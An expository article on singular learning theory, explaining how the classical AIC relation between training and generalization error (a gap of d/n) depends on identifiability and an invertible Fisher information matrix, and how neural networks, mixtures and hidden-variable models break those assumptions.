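# Why singular statistical models such as neural networks and hidden-variable models break the classical relation between training and generalization error

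## Training error, generalization error and the classical relation between them

A statistical model almost always fits the data used to tune it better than it fits new data from the same source. Its misfit on the tuning data is the training error, and its expected misfit on new data is the generalization error. Only the training error can be measured directly, because the generalization error depends on data that do not exist yet. A good part of statistics is therefore about estimating the generalization error from the training error.

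In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published a simple way to estimate generalization error from training error. On average the two differ by d/n, where d is the number of adjustable parameters and n is the number of observations. His argument works for regular models, in which different parameter values always give different distributions and neighbouring values can be distinguished from the data in every direction. Statisticians call all other models singular. Neural networks, mixtures, hidden Markov models and most other models with layers or hidden variables are singular, and *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2018) counts almost all learning machines among them. Akaike's argument fails for singular models, but the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has proved a different relation that holds for them under Bayesian learning.

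### Models, losses and errors

Suppose n observations X₁, …, Xₙ come independently from the same unknown distribution q(x), called the true distribution. An observation can be a coin toss, a blood pressure reading or a labeled photograph. A parametric model is a family of candidate distributions p(x|w), one for each value of a parameter w, which is generally a list of d numbers. For a coin, w is a single number, the probability of heads, while for a neural network it is the full list of weights.

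The likelihood of w is the probability of the whole data set under p(x|w) (or the probability density, if the data are continuous). For independent observations this is the product p(X₁|w) × … × p(Xₙ|w). Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward to handle, so statisticians take the natural logarithm, flip the sign and divide by n. The result is the training loss:

Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(Xᵢ|w)

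The maximum likelihood estimator ŵ is the parameter that minimizes the training loss, or equivalently, gives the training data the highest probability. The loss on new data is L(w) = −E[log p(X|w)], where E is the average over a new observation X drawn from q.

Losses are hard to read on their own, because part of every loss has nothing to do with the model. A fair coin costs log 2 ≈ 0.693 per toss even for a forecaster who knows that it is fair. Subtracting the loss of the true distribution on the same data leaves the error:

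K(w) = E[log q(X) − log p(X|w)] on new data

Kₙ(w) = (1/n) Σ [log q(Xᵢ) − log p(Xᵢ|w)] on the training data

K(w) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions coincide. The generalization error of maximum likelihood is K(ŵ) and the training error is Kₙ(ŵ). The training error can be negative, and it cannot be positive if the true distribution is one of the model's distributions, since ŵ fits the training data at least as well as the true distribution does.

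For example, suppose a fair coin lands heads in 60 of 100 tosses, so that ŵ = 0.6. On those tosses, the estimate has a loss of 0.6730 per toss and the true value has a loss of 0.6931, so the training error is −0.0201. On future tosses, the estimate's expected loss is 0.7136 per toss, so the generalization error is +0.0204. The two errors are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. Most of the classical theory explains why this near-symmetry holds beyond this example and how large the two errors are on average.

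### The derivation

A true distribution q(x) is realizable if some parameter w₀ of the model reproduces it exactly, so that p(x|w₀) = q(x). The textbook argument assumes that the true distribution is realizable and that there is only one such w₀. *Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime* (Chen, Bu and Wornell, 2023) lists the further conditions it needs. The parameter set is open (so w₀ is not on its boundary), the log probability has three continuous derivatives with bounds on their size, and the Fisher information matrix is positive and finite.

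That matrix comes in with the shape of the error near the truth. K is zero at w₀ and nowhere negative, so w₀ is the bottom of a valley and the slope there is zero. The first term that survives in a Taylor expansion is the quadratic one:

K(w) ≈ ½ (w − w₀)ᵀ I(w₀) (w − w₀)

Here I(w) is the Fisher information matrix, the d × d average outer product of the gradient of log p(x|w) with itself. With one parameter, it is the average squared slope of the log probability. Where I is large, a small change in the parameter changes the distribution a lot, so neighbouring parameters are easy to tell apart from data. For a coin, I(w) = 1/(w(1 − w)), which is 4 at w = ½. For the estimate of 0.6, the formula then gives an error of ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02, close to the exact 0.0204.

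The estimate ŵ can be approximately normal around w₀ only if it usually falls near w₀. Barnes and Dytso (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Concentration and Entropic Normality of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, prove that it does for models with a single parameter, and their proof depends on there being one true value. Outside any small interval around that value, the expected log likelihood per observation falls short of its maximum by at least some fixed amount, because no other parameter gives the same distribution. ŵ can land outside the interval only if random fluctuation makes up this shortfall, and under their conditions the probability of that shrinks exponentially in n.

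Once ŵ is close to w₀, the central limit theorem takes over. Consider the gradient of the training loss at the true parameter, ∇Lₙ(w₀). It is an average of n independent terms, one for each observation, each with mean zero and covariance I(w₀). By the central limit theorem √n ∇Lₙ(w₀) is approximately normal for large n, with mean zero and covariance I(w₀). (The mean is zero because w₀ minimizes the expected loss.)

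The estimator minimizes the training loss, so the gradient vanishes at ŵ. Expanding that gradient around w₀ gives

0 = ∇Lₙ(ŵ) ≈ ∇Lₙ(w₀) + I(w₀)(ŵ − w₀)

The exact coefficient in the last term is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It settles down to I(w₀) by the law of large numbers, since for a smooth model that contains the truth the average curvature of the loss equals the average outer product of the gradients. Now solve for the deviation:

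ŵ − w₀ ≈ −I(w₀)⁻¹ ∇Lₙ(w₀)

This is a fixed matrix times a nearly normal vector, so it is itself nearly normal, with covariance I⁻¹ (I/n) I⁻¹ = I(w₀)⁻¹/n. Statisticians call this result asymptotic normality. As Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) recall in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, the Cramér-Rao theorem shows that no unbiased estimator in a regular model has a smaller covariance than I⁻¹/n. Maximum likelihood reaches that bound as n grows.

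Now put the spread of the estimate into the quadratic formula for the error. One abbreviation helps:

Q = n (ŵ − w₀)ᵀ I(w₀) (ŵ − w₀)

Q is the squared distance between estimate and truth in units of the estimate's own standard deviation. After rescaling each direction by that standard deviation, Q is a sum of d squared independent standard normal variables. Each square averages 1, so Q averages d. (The distribution of such a sum is the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom.) The generalization error is therefore

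K(ŵ) ≈ Q/2n, with an average of d/2n

The training error follows from an expansion around the other point. At ŵ the training loss has zero slope and, for large n, the same curvature I(w₀), so the loss of the true parameter on the training data is higher than the loss of ŵ by ½ (ŵ − w₀)ᵀ I(w₀) (ŵ − w₀). That is Q/2n again:

Kₙ(ŵ) ≈ −Q/2n, with an average of −d/2n

The loss on new data and the loss on the training data can be pictured as two bowls of identical shape, the first with its bottom at w₀ and the second with its bottom at ŵ. The rise from w₀ to ŵ in the first bowl therefore equals the rise from ŵ to w₀ in the second. The coin example showed this symmetry, with the estimate two standard deviations from the truth and Q equal to 4. Each rise is d/2n on average, so the expected gap between generalization and training error is d/2n + d/2n = d/n.

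With d = 18 parameters and n = 200 observations, the expected generalization error is 18/400 = 0.045, the expected training error is −0.045, and the gap is 0.09. These figures are exact when each observation consists of 18 measurements with independent normal noise of variance 1 and the unknown parameters are the 18 means. In this model the Fisher information is the identity matrix and the losses are exactly quadratic, so no step above is an approximation. Q still varies between data sets, with mean 18 and standard deviation 6, so the generalization error has mean 0.045 and standard deviation 0.015. The training error is its negative in each data set.

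Discrete data behave the same way in the limit. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) proves that, for a distribution over M outcomes, 2n times the divergence from the truth to the maximum likelihood estimate tends to a chi-squared variable with M − 1 degrees of freedom. The M probabilities must add up to 1, which leaves M − 1 free parameters, so a distribution over 19 outcomes is another case of d = 18.

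However, a random quantity can approach a limiting distribution without its average approaching the average of that distribution. This happens with the coin. With probability of about one in 10³⁰, 100 fair tosses all come up the same way. The estimate is then 0 or 1, which assigns zero probability to an outcome that can occur, so its divergence from the truth is infinite. The expected generalization error is therefore infinite for every n, and 1/2n is only the mean of the limiting distribution. Barnes and Dytso exclude this problem by requiring that the parameter stay within a bounded range and that neither the slope of the log likelihood nor the slope's rate of change take extreme values too often. Under those conditions, every moment of the rescaled estimation error converges to the corresponding moment of the normal distribution. For the coin, restricting w to the range from 0.01 to 0.99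 is enough.

### The Akaike information criterion

The training error is not something that anyone can compute in practice, since it contains q. The training loss is. Fortunately the two differ only by the loss of the true distribution on the training data, and on average over data sets that loss equals the loss of the true distribution on new data. It cancels from the gap, so that

expected generalization loss ≈ expected training loss + d/n

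The right-hand side suggests an estimate, and this is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = Lₙ(ŵ) + d/n

The criterion's expected value matches the expected generalization loss up to terms that vanish faster than 1/n, provided that the model is regular and the true distribution is realizable. *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) states both conditions explicitly. Akaike's own version is 2n times as large, so textbooks and software usually show it as −2 times the maximum log likelihood plus 2d.

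The correction depends only on d and n, both of which are known, even though the parameter w₀ is unknown and the matrix I(w₀) can vary with it. This is because the matrix enters the calculation twice. It determines how much a deviation in each direction increases the error, and its inverse determines the typical size of the deviation. If a parameter is estimated imprecisely, that is because changing it hardly alters the distribution, so a mistake in it also adds little error. The two effects cancel, and each parameter contributes 1/2n whatever the true distribution is.

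Under the assumptions so far, one could also have predicted the generalization error itself, d/2n, without looking at the data. The gap is the more useful quantity because a person who compares models does not know which of them contain the truth. A model that is too simple has an additional error that no amount of data removes. That error is unknown, but it appears in the training loss and in the generalization loss alike, and the gap stays close to d/n as long as the model is not far wrong. Akaike worked on exactly this intermediate case. de Leeuw (2011), in *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*, a commentary on Akaike's paper of the same name, singles it out as the really interesting one. (For models that are further off, the Takeuchi criterion puts another number in place of d.)

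Suppose that on 200 observations a model with 18 parameters reaches a training loss of 1.200 and a model with 6 parameters reaches 1.240. The larger model fits better, as larger models tend to. Adding d/n gives 1.290 for the larger model and 1.270 for the smaller, so the smaller model has the lower AIC.

Before AIC, according to de Leeuw, people chose the number of factors in a factor analysis by inspecting a list of residual eigenvalues or by running a series of chi-squared tests that most of them knew to be less than optimal. AIC gave an answer without extra computation, and that, together with Akaike's many applied examples, made it popular quickly. On one time series, the statistician Peter Whittle had used likelihood-ratio tests and settled on a model that goes back 4 time steps, whereas Akaike's criterion chose 65. The 1973 paper mixed exact and asymptotic identities and gave no precise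 regularity conditions, though Akaike and his students later supplied rigorous versions. De Leeuw thinks that many readers skipped the theoretical section and went on to the examples, so they may have learned the formula without its conditions.

The relation holds on average over data sets and can be well off for any single one. Watanabe (2018), in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case*, points out that n times the gap remains a random variable as n grows, rather than converging to a constant. In the coin example the gap was 0.0405, about four times the 0.01 that d/n predicts. The two errors also move in opposite directions. A sample that pulls ŵ far from the truth lowers the training loss and raises the generalization error, so adding a constant to the training loss cannot correct for this.

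A second, larger source of noise is that the loss of the true distribution on a finite sample fluctuates around its mean. In the model with 18 normal measurements and 200 observations, the standard deviation of this fluctuation is 0.21, more than twice the correction of 0.09. AIC is therefore a rather poor estimate of how well a single model will do in absolute terms. It is better for comparing models on the same data, because the fluctuation is the same for all of them and cancels when one AIC is subtracted from another.

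### Bayesian prediction gives the same figures

Maximum likelihood commits itself to one parameter. A Bayesian statistician instead keeps a whole distribution over parameters. It starts as the prior, φ(w), which expresses what is plausible before the data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that it integrates to 1, and the result is the posterior:

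posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) exp(−n Lₙ(w))

There are two natural ways to predict from the posterior. Bayes prediction averages the model's distributions p(x|w) over the posterior and uses the average as the predictive distribution. Gibbs prediction draws one parameter w at random from the posterior and predicts with p(x|w). The training and generalization errors of Bayes prediction are the same log ratios as before, with the averaged distribution in place of p(x|ŵ). For Gibbs prediction, they are the errors of a single draw, averaged over the posterior.

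In a regular model, the quadratic approximation determines the shape of the posterior. Near ŵ the training loss is approximately Lₙ(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ I(w₀) (w − ŵ). Substituting this into the exponent makes the posterior approximately normal, with mean ŵ and covariance I(w₀)⁻¹/n. The prior drops out because a smooth prior that is nonzero at w₀ is practically constant over a region whose width shrinks like 1/√n. This is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which the *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024) liken to a central limit theorem for the posterior. *A Bernstein-von Mises Theorem for Generalized Fiducial Distributions* (2024) traces it from Laplace in 1810, through Sergei Bernstein in 1917 and Richard von Mises in 1931, to a first formal proof by Joseph Doob in 1949. Later proofs, beginning with Lucien Le Cam's in 1953, rest on the same regularity conditions as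 the normality of the maximum likelihood estimator, because both theorems come from the same quadratic expansion.

The estimate ŵ scatters around w₀ with covariance I⁻¹/n from one data set to the next, and the posterior scatters around ŵ with the same covariance. Both spreads add to the error of a single draw from the posterior, so its expected generalization error is d/2n + d/2n = d/n. On the training data, the error of ŵ is on average d/2n lower than that of w₀. The posterior spread raises the draw's error by the same amount, so the draw's expected training error is zero.

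Averaging the distributions gives a lower expected loss than drawing one of them. To order 1/n, the loss of the averaged distribution at a point x equals the average loss of the single draws minus half the posterior variance of log p(x|w). Averaged over x, that variance is d/n, because the slopes of the log probability contribute I, the posterior contributes I⁻¹/n, and the matrices cancel again. Subtracting half of it, d/2n, from the Gibbs values gives d/2n on new data and −d/2n on the training data, the same as for maximum likelihood. Watanabe obtains these values as the regular special case of more general formulas.

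| Method | Expected training error | Expected generalization error | Gap | With d = 18, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −d/2n | d/2n | d/n | −0.045, 0.045, 0.09 |
| Bayes prediction | −d/2n | d/2n | d/n | −0.045, 0.045, 0.09 |
| Gibbs prediction | 0 | d/n | d/n | 0, 0.09, 0.09 |

The gap is the same in every row. Chen and colleagues start from an information measure of how strongly the chosen parameter depends on the data and arrive at the same penalty of d/n for a parameter drawn from the posterior. In the model with 18 normal measurements, which again allows an exact check, Bayes prediction with a flat prior has an expected generalization error of (d/2) log(1 + 1/n), or 0.0449, and an expected training error of −0.0447.

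For a regular model with plenty of data, then, maximum likelihood and Bayesian inference give the same leading term for the training error and the same leading term for the generalization error. This agreement does not hold for singular models.

### The premises

Four premises carry the argument, for the estimator and the posterior alike.

1. There is one true parameter. Exactly one w₀ satisfies p(x|w₀) = q(x). Without it ŵ has no single point to approach, and there is no fixed centre for the expansions. The premise has two halves, existence and uniqueness, and the loss of existence does less harm. If no parameter reproduces the truth but a single one comes closest, most of the derivation survives with that parameter in the place of w₀.

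2. The Fisher information matrix is invertible at w₀. The derivation divides by this matrix to obtain the deviation ŵ − w₀, and its inverse is the covariance of both the estimator and the posterior. The cancellation that turns a matrix product into the plain number d also depends on it. If I(w₀) has a zero eigenvalue, then in some direction the data carry no information to first order, and the formula I⁻¹/n has no meaning.

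3. The quadratic approximation is valid where the estimate falls, and for Bayesian prediction wherever the posterior has appreciable weight. It is not enough that the loss looks quadratic in some tiny neighbourhood of w₀ if ŵ usually lands outside it. *A generalized AIC for models with singularities and boundaries* (2022) makes the point that the common derivations of AIC use Taylor series at the true and at the estimated parameter, and that these do not exist at singularities or boundaries. A boundary is the simplest case. Take normal data with variance 1 and a mean that the model requires to be zero or more, and let the true mean be exactly zero. In half of all data sets the sample average is negative and the estimate sticks at zero. Its distribution is not normal for any n, and the expected gap is 1/2n where the parameter count predicts 1/n.

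4. The number of observations n is large against the number of parameters d. Every step drops terms that vanish faster than 1/n while d stays fixed. With 200 observations and 18 parameters this is usually reasonable. A network with more weights than training examples is another matter, and Chen and colleagues begin from a phenomenon there that the classical criteria do not predict: test loss can fall again as a model grows beyond the size at which it fits its training data perfectly.

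## Nonidentifiable parameters and singular Fisher information

The classical relation needs a single true parameter and an invertible Fisher information matrix. Models with layers or hidden variables usually lack both, mostly because at some parameter values part of the model has no effect on the distribution.

### Two conditions and how they are linked

In the precise definition that Watanabe uses, a regular model is identifiable (different parameters always give different distributions) and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite at every parameter, so that uᵀI(w)u is greater than zero for every nonzero direction u. A model that fails either condition is singular. (Mathematicians also call a matrix singular if it has no inverse. The two uses fit together, because a Fisher information matrix that is not positive definite has no inverse.)

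The two conditions are linked through the gradient of the log probability. Since I(w) is the average outer product of that gradient with itself,

uᵀ I(w) u = E[(u · ∇ log p(x|w))²]

The expression in the round brackets is the rate at which log p(x|w) changes as the parameter moves in direction u. The average of its square can't be negative, and is zero only if the rate is zero for almost every x.

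Suppose every parameter on a path w(t) gives the same distribution. Then log p(x|w(t)) does not change with t, so its derivative along the path, w′(t) · ∇ log p, is zero for every x. The Fisher information in the direction of the path is therefore zero, so the Fisher information matrix has no inverse anywhere on the path.

This argument requires a continuous path of parameters that share a distribution. If only a few isolated parameters share one, the Fisher information matrix can be invertible at each of them. A singular matrix also doesn't imply that such a path exists, because the distribution's rate of change can be zero at a point even though every step away from it, however small, changes the distribution. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) states the same asymmetry for networks whose outputs are polynomials. An unusually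 large set of equivalent weights always lowers the rank of the matrix of first derivatives, but the rank can also drop without one.

### One hidden unit

For a regression model y = f(x, w) + ε with standard normal noise ε, log p(y|x, w) is −½(y − f(x, w))² up to a constant, and its gradient with respect to w is ε∇f. Because ε² has mean 1 and is independent of x, the Fisher information matrix is the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ over the inputs.

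The smallest neural network with a hidden unit is f(x) = a tanh(bx). It multiplies the input by b, applies tanh (an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0), and multiplies the result by a. The two slopes are

∂f/∂a = tanh(bx) and ∂f/∂b = a x sech²(bx)

where sech² is the derivative of tanh. The entries of the 2 × 2 matrix are therefore

I₁₁ = E[tanh²(bx)]

I₁₂ = I₂₁ = a E[x tanh(bx) sech²(bx)]

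I₂₂ = a² E[x² sech⁴(bx)]

If a = 0, every entry except I₁₁ is zero. If b = 0, every entry except I₂₂ is zero, so the determinant is zero in both cases. Anywhere else, the determinant could be zero only if the two slopes were proportional as functions of x. This would require sinh(2bx) to be proportional to x, and it is not. So if the inputs have a continuous distribution, the matrix is invertible everywhere except on the axes a = 0 and b = 0.

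Every parameter on the axes gives the zero function. If a = 0, the output ignores the hidden unit, so b can take any value. If b = 0, the hidden unit always outputs tanh(0) = 0, so a can take any value. Amari and colleagues call the set of parameters with this kind of freedom the critical set.

The critical set depends only on the model, whereas the set of true parameters, W₀, also depends on the true distribution. If the data are pure noise around zero, W₀ consists of the two axes. If the true function is 2 tanh(3x), W₀ consists of the points (2, 3) and (−2, −3), and the Fisher information matrix is invertible at both. The model is singular in both cases, because a regular model must have an invertible matrix at every parameter.

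The matrix also approaches singularity gradually as the parameters near the axes. At a = 1 and b = 0.1, with standard normal inputs, its eigenvalues are about 0.95 and 0.000002. For small b, tanh(bx) is nearly bx, so the function is nearly abx and the data determine the product ab well. Only the slight curvature of tanh distinguishes a large a with a small b from a small a with a large b.

### A mixture of two normal distributions

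A mixture model describes a population made up of groups when nobody recorded which observation came from which group. With two groups and known variance 1, its density is

p(x) = v ψ(x − μ₁) + (1 − v) ψ(x − μ₂)

where ψ is the standard normal density, v is the share of the first group, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the group means. Amari and colleagues describe its critical set by the equation

v(1 − v)(μ₁ − μ₂) = 0

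If v = 0, the first group is empty and μ₁ is free. If v = 1, the second group is empty and μ₂ is free. If the means coincide, the two groups are the same and v is free. A single normal distribution with mean μ₀ therefore corresponds to three lines or line segments in the three-dimensional parameter space, and the first two meet the third at its ends.

At a point where the means coincide and v is neither 0 nor 1, the Fisher information matrix has rank 1, so it is zero along two of the three parameter directions. Only one of these two follows a path of equivalent parameters. The other moves the means apart while keeping the overall mean fixed. If u is the distance between them, this raises the variance of the mixture by v(1 − v)u². The distribution therefore changes only at second order in u, and its first derivative with respect to u is zero at u = 0.

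Amari and colleagues calculate that, for small u, the information about the distance is 2v²(1 − v)²u² to leading order. When the groups are equal in size and half a standard deviation apart, this is about 0.03, compared with about 1 for the overall mean. A statistician would therefore need about 30 times as many observations to estimate the distance as precisely as the mean, even with v known.

*Illustrating Watanabe's Singular Learning Theory with a Gaussian Mixture Model* simplifies the model by fixing one component at zero, which leaves a share a and a mean μ for the other. If the truth is a standard normal distribution, W₀ is the cross a = 0 or μ = 0, and near the crossing the error is

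K(a, μ) ≈ ½ a²μ²

When the true function is zero, the network a tanh(bx) has an error of approximately ½ a²b² E[x²] near the point where the lines a = 0 and b = 0 cross. The classical derivation treats the error near the truth as a quadratic bowl. At this crossing, however, the quadratic term is zero and the lowest-order nonzero term has degree four, so no rescaling or rotation of the parameters can produce such a bowl.

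### Smaller networks inside larger ones

Larger networks have many opportunities for such redundancy. Suppose that the true function is 3 tanh(2x) and that the model has two hidden units:

f(x) = v₁ tanh(w₁x) + v₂ tanh(w₂x)

One unit is enough to represent the function. If v₁ = 3 and w₁ = 2, the second unit contributes nothing when v₂ = 0, whatever the value of w₂, or when w₂ = 0, whatever the value of v₂. The second unit can also duplicate the first. If w₁ = w₂ = 2, any outgoing weights that add up to 3 give the right function. Raising v₁ and lowering v₂ by the same amount then leaves the function unchanged, so the Fisher information in that direction is zero.

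Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, work out the dimensions for tanh networks with L inputs and a bias (an adjustable constant) at each hidden unit and at the output. Take a network with one unit fewer that has no redundancy of its own. In the larger network its function corresponds to:

- a flat set of L + 1 dimensions, where the extra unit has no outgoing weight and its incoming weights and bias are free
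- a two-dimensional surface, where the extra unit receives no input and contributes a constant that the output bias cancels
- a line, where the extra unit duplicates another one and the two share the outgoing weight

With 10 inputs these have 11, 2 and 1 dimensions. Swapping units and reversing signs produces further copies of each.

The larger network can represent every function the smaller one can, but each parameter vector of the smaller network corresponds to a continuum of parameter vectors in the larger one that represent the same function. The Fisher information matrix is singular everywhere on this continuum.

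In *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons* (1995), Fukumizu showed that the Fisher information matrix of a network with one hidden layer is singular if and only if some hidden unit has zero incoming weights, some hidden unit has zero outgoing weights, or two hidden units have the same incoming weights and bias up to an overall sign. The theorem assumes that the hidden units use the logistic function (a rescaled tanh) and that the input density is continuous and positive everywhere.

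For the "only if" part, Fukumizu has to show that without redundancy the partial derivatives of the function with respect to the weights are linearly independent. He extends them to complex inputs, where the logistic function becomes infinite at certain points. These points differ between units with different weights, so the infinities cannot all cancel in a linear combination of the derivatives unless every coefficient is zero.

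This is a problem for AIC, which people use to decide, for example, whether a network needs five hidden units or only four. If four are enough, the true parameters of the five-unit network all lie in its singular set, where the derivation of the correction d/n is not valid.

For deeper networks, Kohn and colleagues prove a similar result when every hidden unit raises its input to a fixed power r. The matrix of first derivatives falls below its maximum rank exactly where some unit is inactive or redundant, if r exceeds 9(D(D − 1))^(L−1), where D is the largest number of units in any layer after the input and L is the number of layers of weights. For two hidden layers and a largest width of 2, r must exceed 36. Networks used in practice don't have such activations, so the theorem is better evidence for a general pattern than for any particular one of them.

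### Other models with the same structure

In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state changes at random from one step to the next, and each state produces observations with its own probabilities. If two states have the same observation probabilities, some of the transition probabilities between them don't affect the data. The observation probabilities of a state that the system never enters don't affect the data either.

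A Boltzmann machine is a network of binary units, some of them hidden, with a strength for each connection. If all of a hidden unit's connections have zero strength, its bias still determines how often it is on, but the bias can take any value without affecting the visible units.

Reduced rank regression predicts several outputs by y = BAx + noise, where A compresses the inputs to r numbers and B maps these to the outputs. For any invertible r × r matrix G, replacing A by GA and B by BG⁻¹ leaves BA unchanged. With 5 inputs, 4 outputs and r = 2, the model has 18 parameters, but a 4 × 5 matrix of rank 2 has only 14 degrees of freedom. At least four eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix are therefore zero at every parameter. If the true matrix has rank 1 or 0, at least one of the two compressed numbers is unnecessary, and the set of parameters that produce the true matrix has a higher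 dimension.

Many modern networks use the ReLU activation, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the change. Each unit therefore has a path of parameters that give the same network output. If a network has 1,000 hidden units and no zero weights, its Fisher information matrix has at least 1,000 zero eigenvalues, even if every unit is useful. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) find in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that the Fisher information matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is degenerate at all nontrivial weights. In a tanh network, it is degenerate only on a thin set of weights.

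### Five cases that are easy to confuse

A model can have several equivalent parameters, a singular Fisher information matrix or an irregular set of functions, and these are three different properties. The differences matter because maximum likelihood selects a function regardless of how it is parameterized, whereas a Bayesian prior is a distribution over the parameters. Five regression functions illustrate the differences. The noise is again standard normal, and the inputs are independent standard normal variables.

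| Regression function | True function | True parameters W₀ | Fisher information on W₀ | Set of functions near the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w²x | 4x | w = 2 and w = −2 | 16 at both points | smooth |
| (a + b)x | 3x | the line a + b = 3 | rank 1 out of 2 | smooth |
| w³x | 0 | w = 0 | 0 | smooth |
| abx | 0 | the cross ab = 0 | rank 1, but 0 at the crossing | smooth |
| a tanh(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) | 0 | the plane a = 0 and the line b₁ = b₂ = 0 | rank 1 on the plane, 2 on the line, 0 where they meet | cone point |

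The model w²x, with w not 0, is nonidentifiable, but this is harmless. The error is an ordinary quadratic bowl near w = 2, with an identical bowl near w = −2. Allowing only positive w would make the model regular without losing any functions other than zero. Tanh networks have a lot of this kind of duplication. Reordering 10 hidden units and reversing the signs of any of them gives 10! × 2¹⁰ (about 3.7 billion) equivalent settings of the weights, which are isolated from one another if no unit is redundant.

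In the model **(a + b)x**, the redundancy is the same everywhere. The data determine the sum s = a + b but not the difference, and writing the model in terms of s gives the regular one-parameter model sx. Rescaling ReLU units gives the same kind of redundancy as long as the weights are not zero, and so does reduced rank regression when the true matrix has the full rank r. Murfet and colleagues call a model and truth minimally singular if, near each true parameter, the error is a sum of squares in fewer directions than there are parameters. The number of those directions then replaces d.

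The model w³x is identifiable because different values of w give different slopes. Yet its derivative with respect to w, 3w²x, is zero at w = 0, and so is the Fisher information, 9w⁴. The error is ½w⁶, which is much flatter than a quadratic near 0. Using the slope s = w³ as the parameter gives a regular model, but the inverse map, w = ∛s, isn't smooth at s = 0 because its derivative is infinite there. A prior that is smooth in w is therefore not smooth in s.

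When the model is abx and the true slope is 0, the set of functions is as simple as before, since the slope ab can be any real number, but W₀ is the cross ab = 0. If the true slope were 6, W₀ would be the smooth curve ab = 6, and the case would resemble (a + b)x. Watanabe and Amari, in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, use a version with several inputs, in which a multiplies a linear combination with coefficients bⱼ. They point out that renaming the products wⱼ = abⱼ turns it into an ordinary linear regression, which is regular. Because both parameterizations give the same functions, the model is convenient for isolating the effect of the parameters.

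**a tanh(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) at 0.** No renaming helps here, because the set of functions is itself irregular. Every multiple of tanh(x₁) belongs to the set, and so does every multiple of tanh(x₂). But the sum of tanh(x₁) and tanh(x₂) does not, since it takes two hidden units to produce it. A smooth surface looks flat if one zooms in far enough, and on a flat surface through zero, sums of functions stay on the surface. Near the zero function, this set instead looks like a bundle of straight lines through one point, like the tip of a cone. (The network with one input has a cone point as well, because tanh(x) + tanh(2x) is not a multiple of any tanh(bx). With two inputs the lines also differ in direction in the input space, which makes the cone easier to picture.)

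Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, proves a general version of this for fully connected networks whose units compute powers. The functions such a network can represent, together with their limits, always form a cone with its tip at the zero function. The tip is smooth only if the cone contains every polynomial of the appropriate degree. The model abx meets this condition, but most networks do not.

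Geometers have a separate definition of singularity for sets of functions. According to *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (2025), a point of such a set is singular if its tangent space has more dimensions than at a typical point. In linear networks with a narrow middle layer, for example, the singular points are exactly the linear maps of lower rank than the layer allows. Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025), in *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, warn that neither this notion nor Watanabe's implies the other. In a large class of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of the input, the first derivatives have full rank everywhere except where the function is zero, but the set of functions still crosses itself.

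Such crossings do not even require a smaller network. Graziani's example has two inputs, two hidden layers of two squaring units, and two outputs, which compute (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)². The second hidden layer can square x² + y² and x² − y². It can also square x² + y² and 2xy, because

(x² + y²)² = (x² − y²)² + (2xy)²

With complex weights, there are three such solutions that differ by more than reordering and rescaling. Each uses every unit and has no duplicate units, and the first derivatives have maximum rank at all three. The set of functions is still singular at that point. So singularities usually come from a smaller model inside a larger one, but not always.

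### Early history

These problems first appeared in mixture models. Amari and colleagues trace remarks on the strange behaviour of the mixture likelihood to Harold Hotelling and Hermann Weyl in 1939. For neural networks, the subject began with the purely mathematical question of which weights compute the same function.

Robert Hecht-Nielsen asked in 1990 when two parameter settings of a neural network compute the same function, and Héctor Sussmann answered the question in 1992 for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Farrugia-Roberts (2023) restates the theorem in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*. A network is reducible if a smaller one could compute the same function. This happens when a hidden unit's incoming or outgoing weights are all zero, or when two units have identical or exactly opposite incoming weights and biases. Two irreducible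 networks compute the same function only if reordering hidden units and reversing the signs of their weights and biases turns one network into the other.

Věra Kůrková and Paul Kainen extended the result to other activation functions in 1994. In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, Fefferman and Markel extended it to several hidden layers. They proved that the output determines a tanh network up to the obvious symmetries, under conditions that hold for almost all weights.

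These theorems exclude reducible networks as exceptions of zero volume, although those networks cause the statistical problems. Farrugia-Roberts studied them for one hidden layer and showed that all the weight settings equivalent to a reducible network form a single connected set, because a spare unit leaves room to move the others around. If half of the units are unnecessary, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two equivalent settings.

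Halbert White noted in 1989 that a neural network's information matrix may not have an inverse. In 1993, Katsuyuki Hagiwara, Naohiro Toda and Shiro Usui found that AIC did not work well for choosing the number of hidden units. According to Amari and colleagues, others had long reported poor results with AIC, but Hagiwara's group was the first to identify the singular structure as the cause.

Fukumizu's 1995 theorem had a more practical purpose, choosing the most informative training inputs. This required inverting the information matrix, so he made the training procedure delete redundant units as it ran. In Fukumizu (1999), *Generalization Error of Linear Neural Networks in Unidentifiable Cases*, he studied the error of maximum likelihood when a smaller linear network would have been enough.

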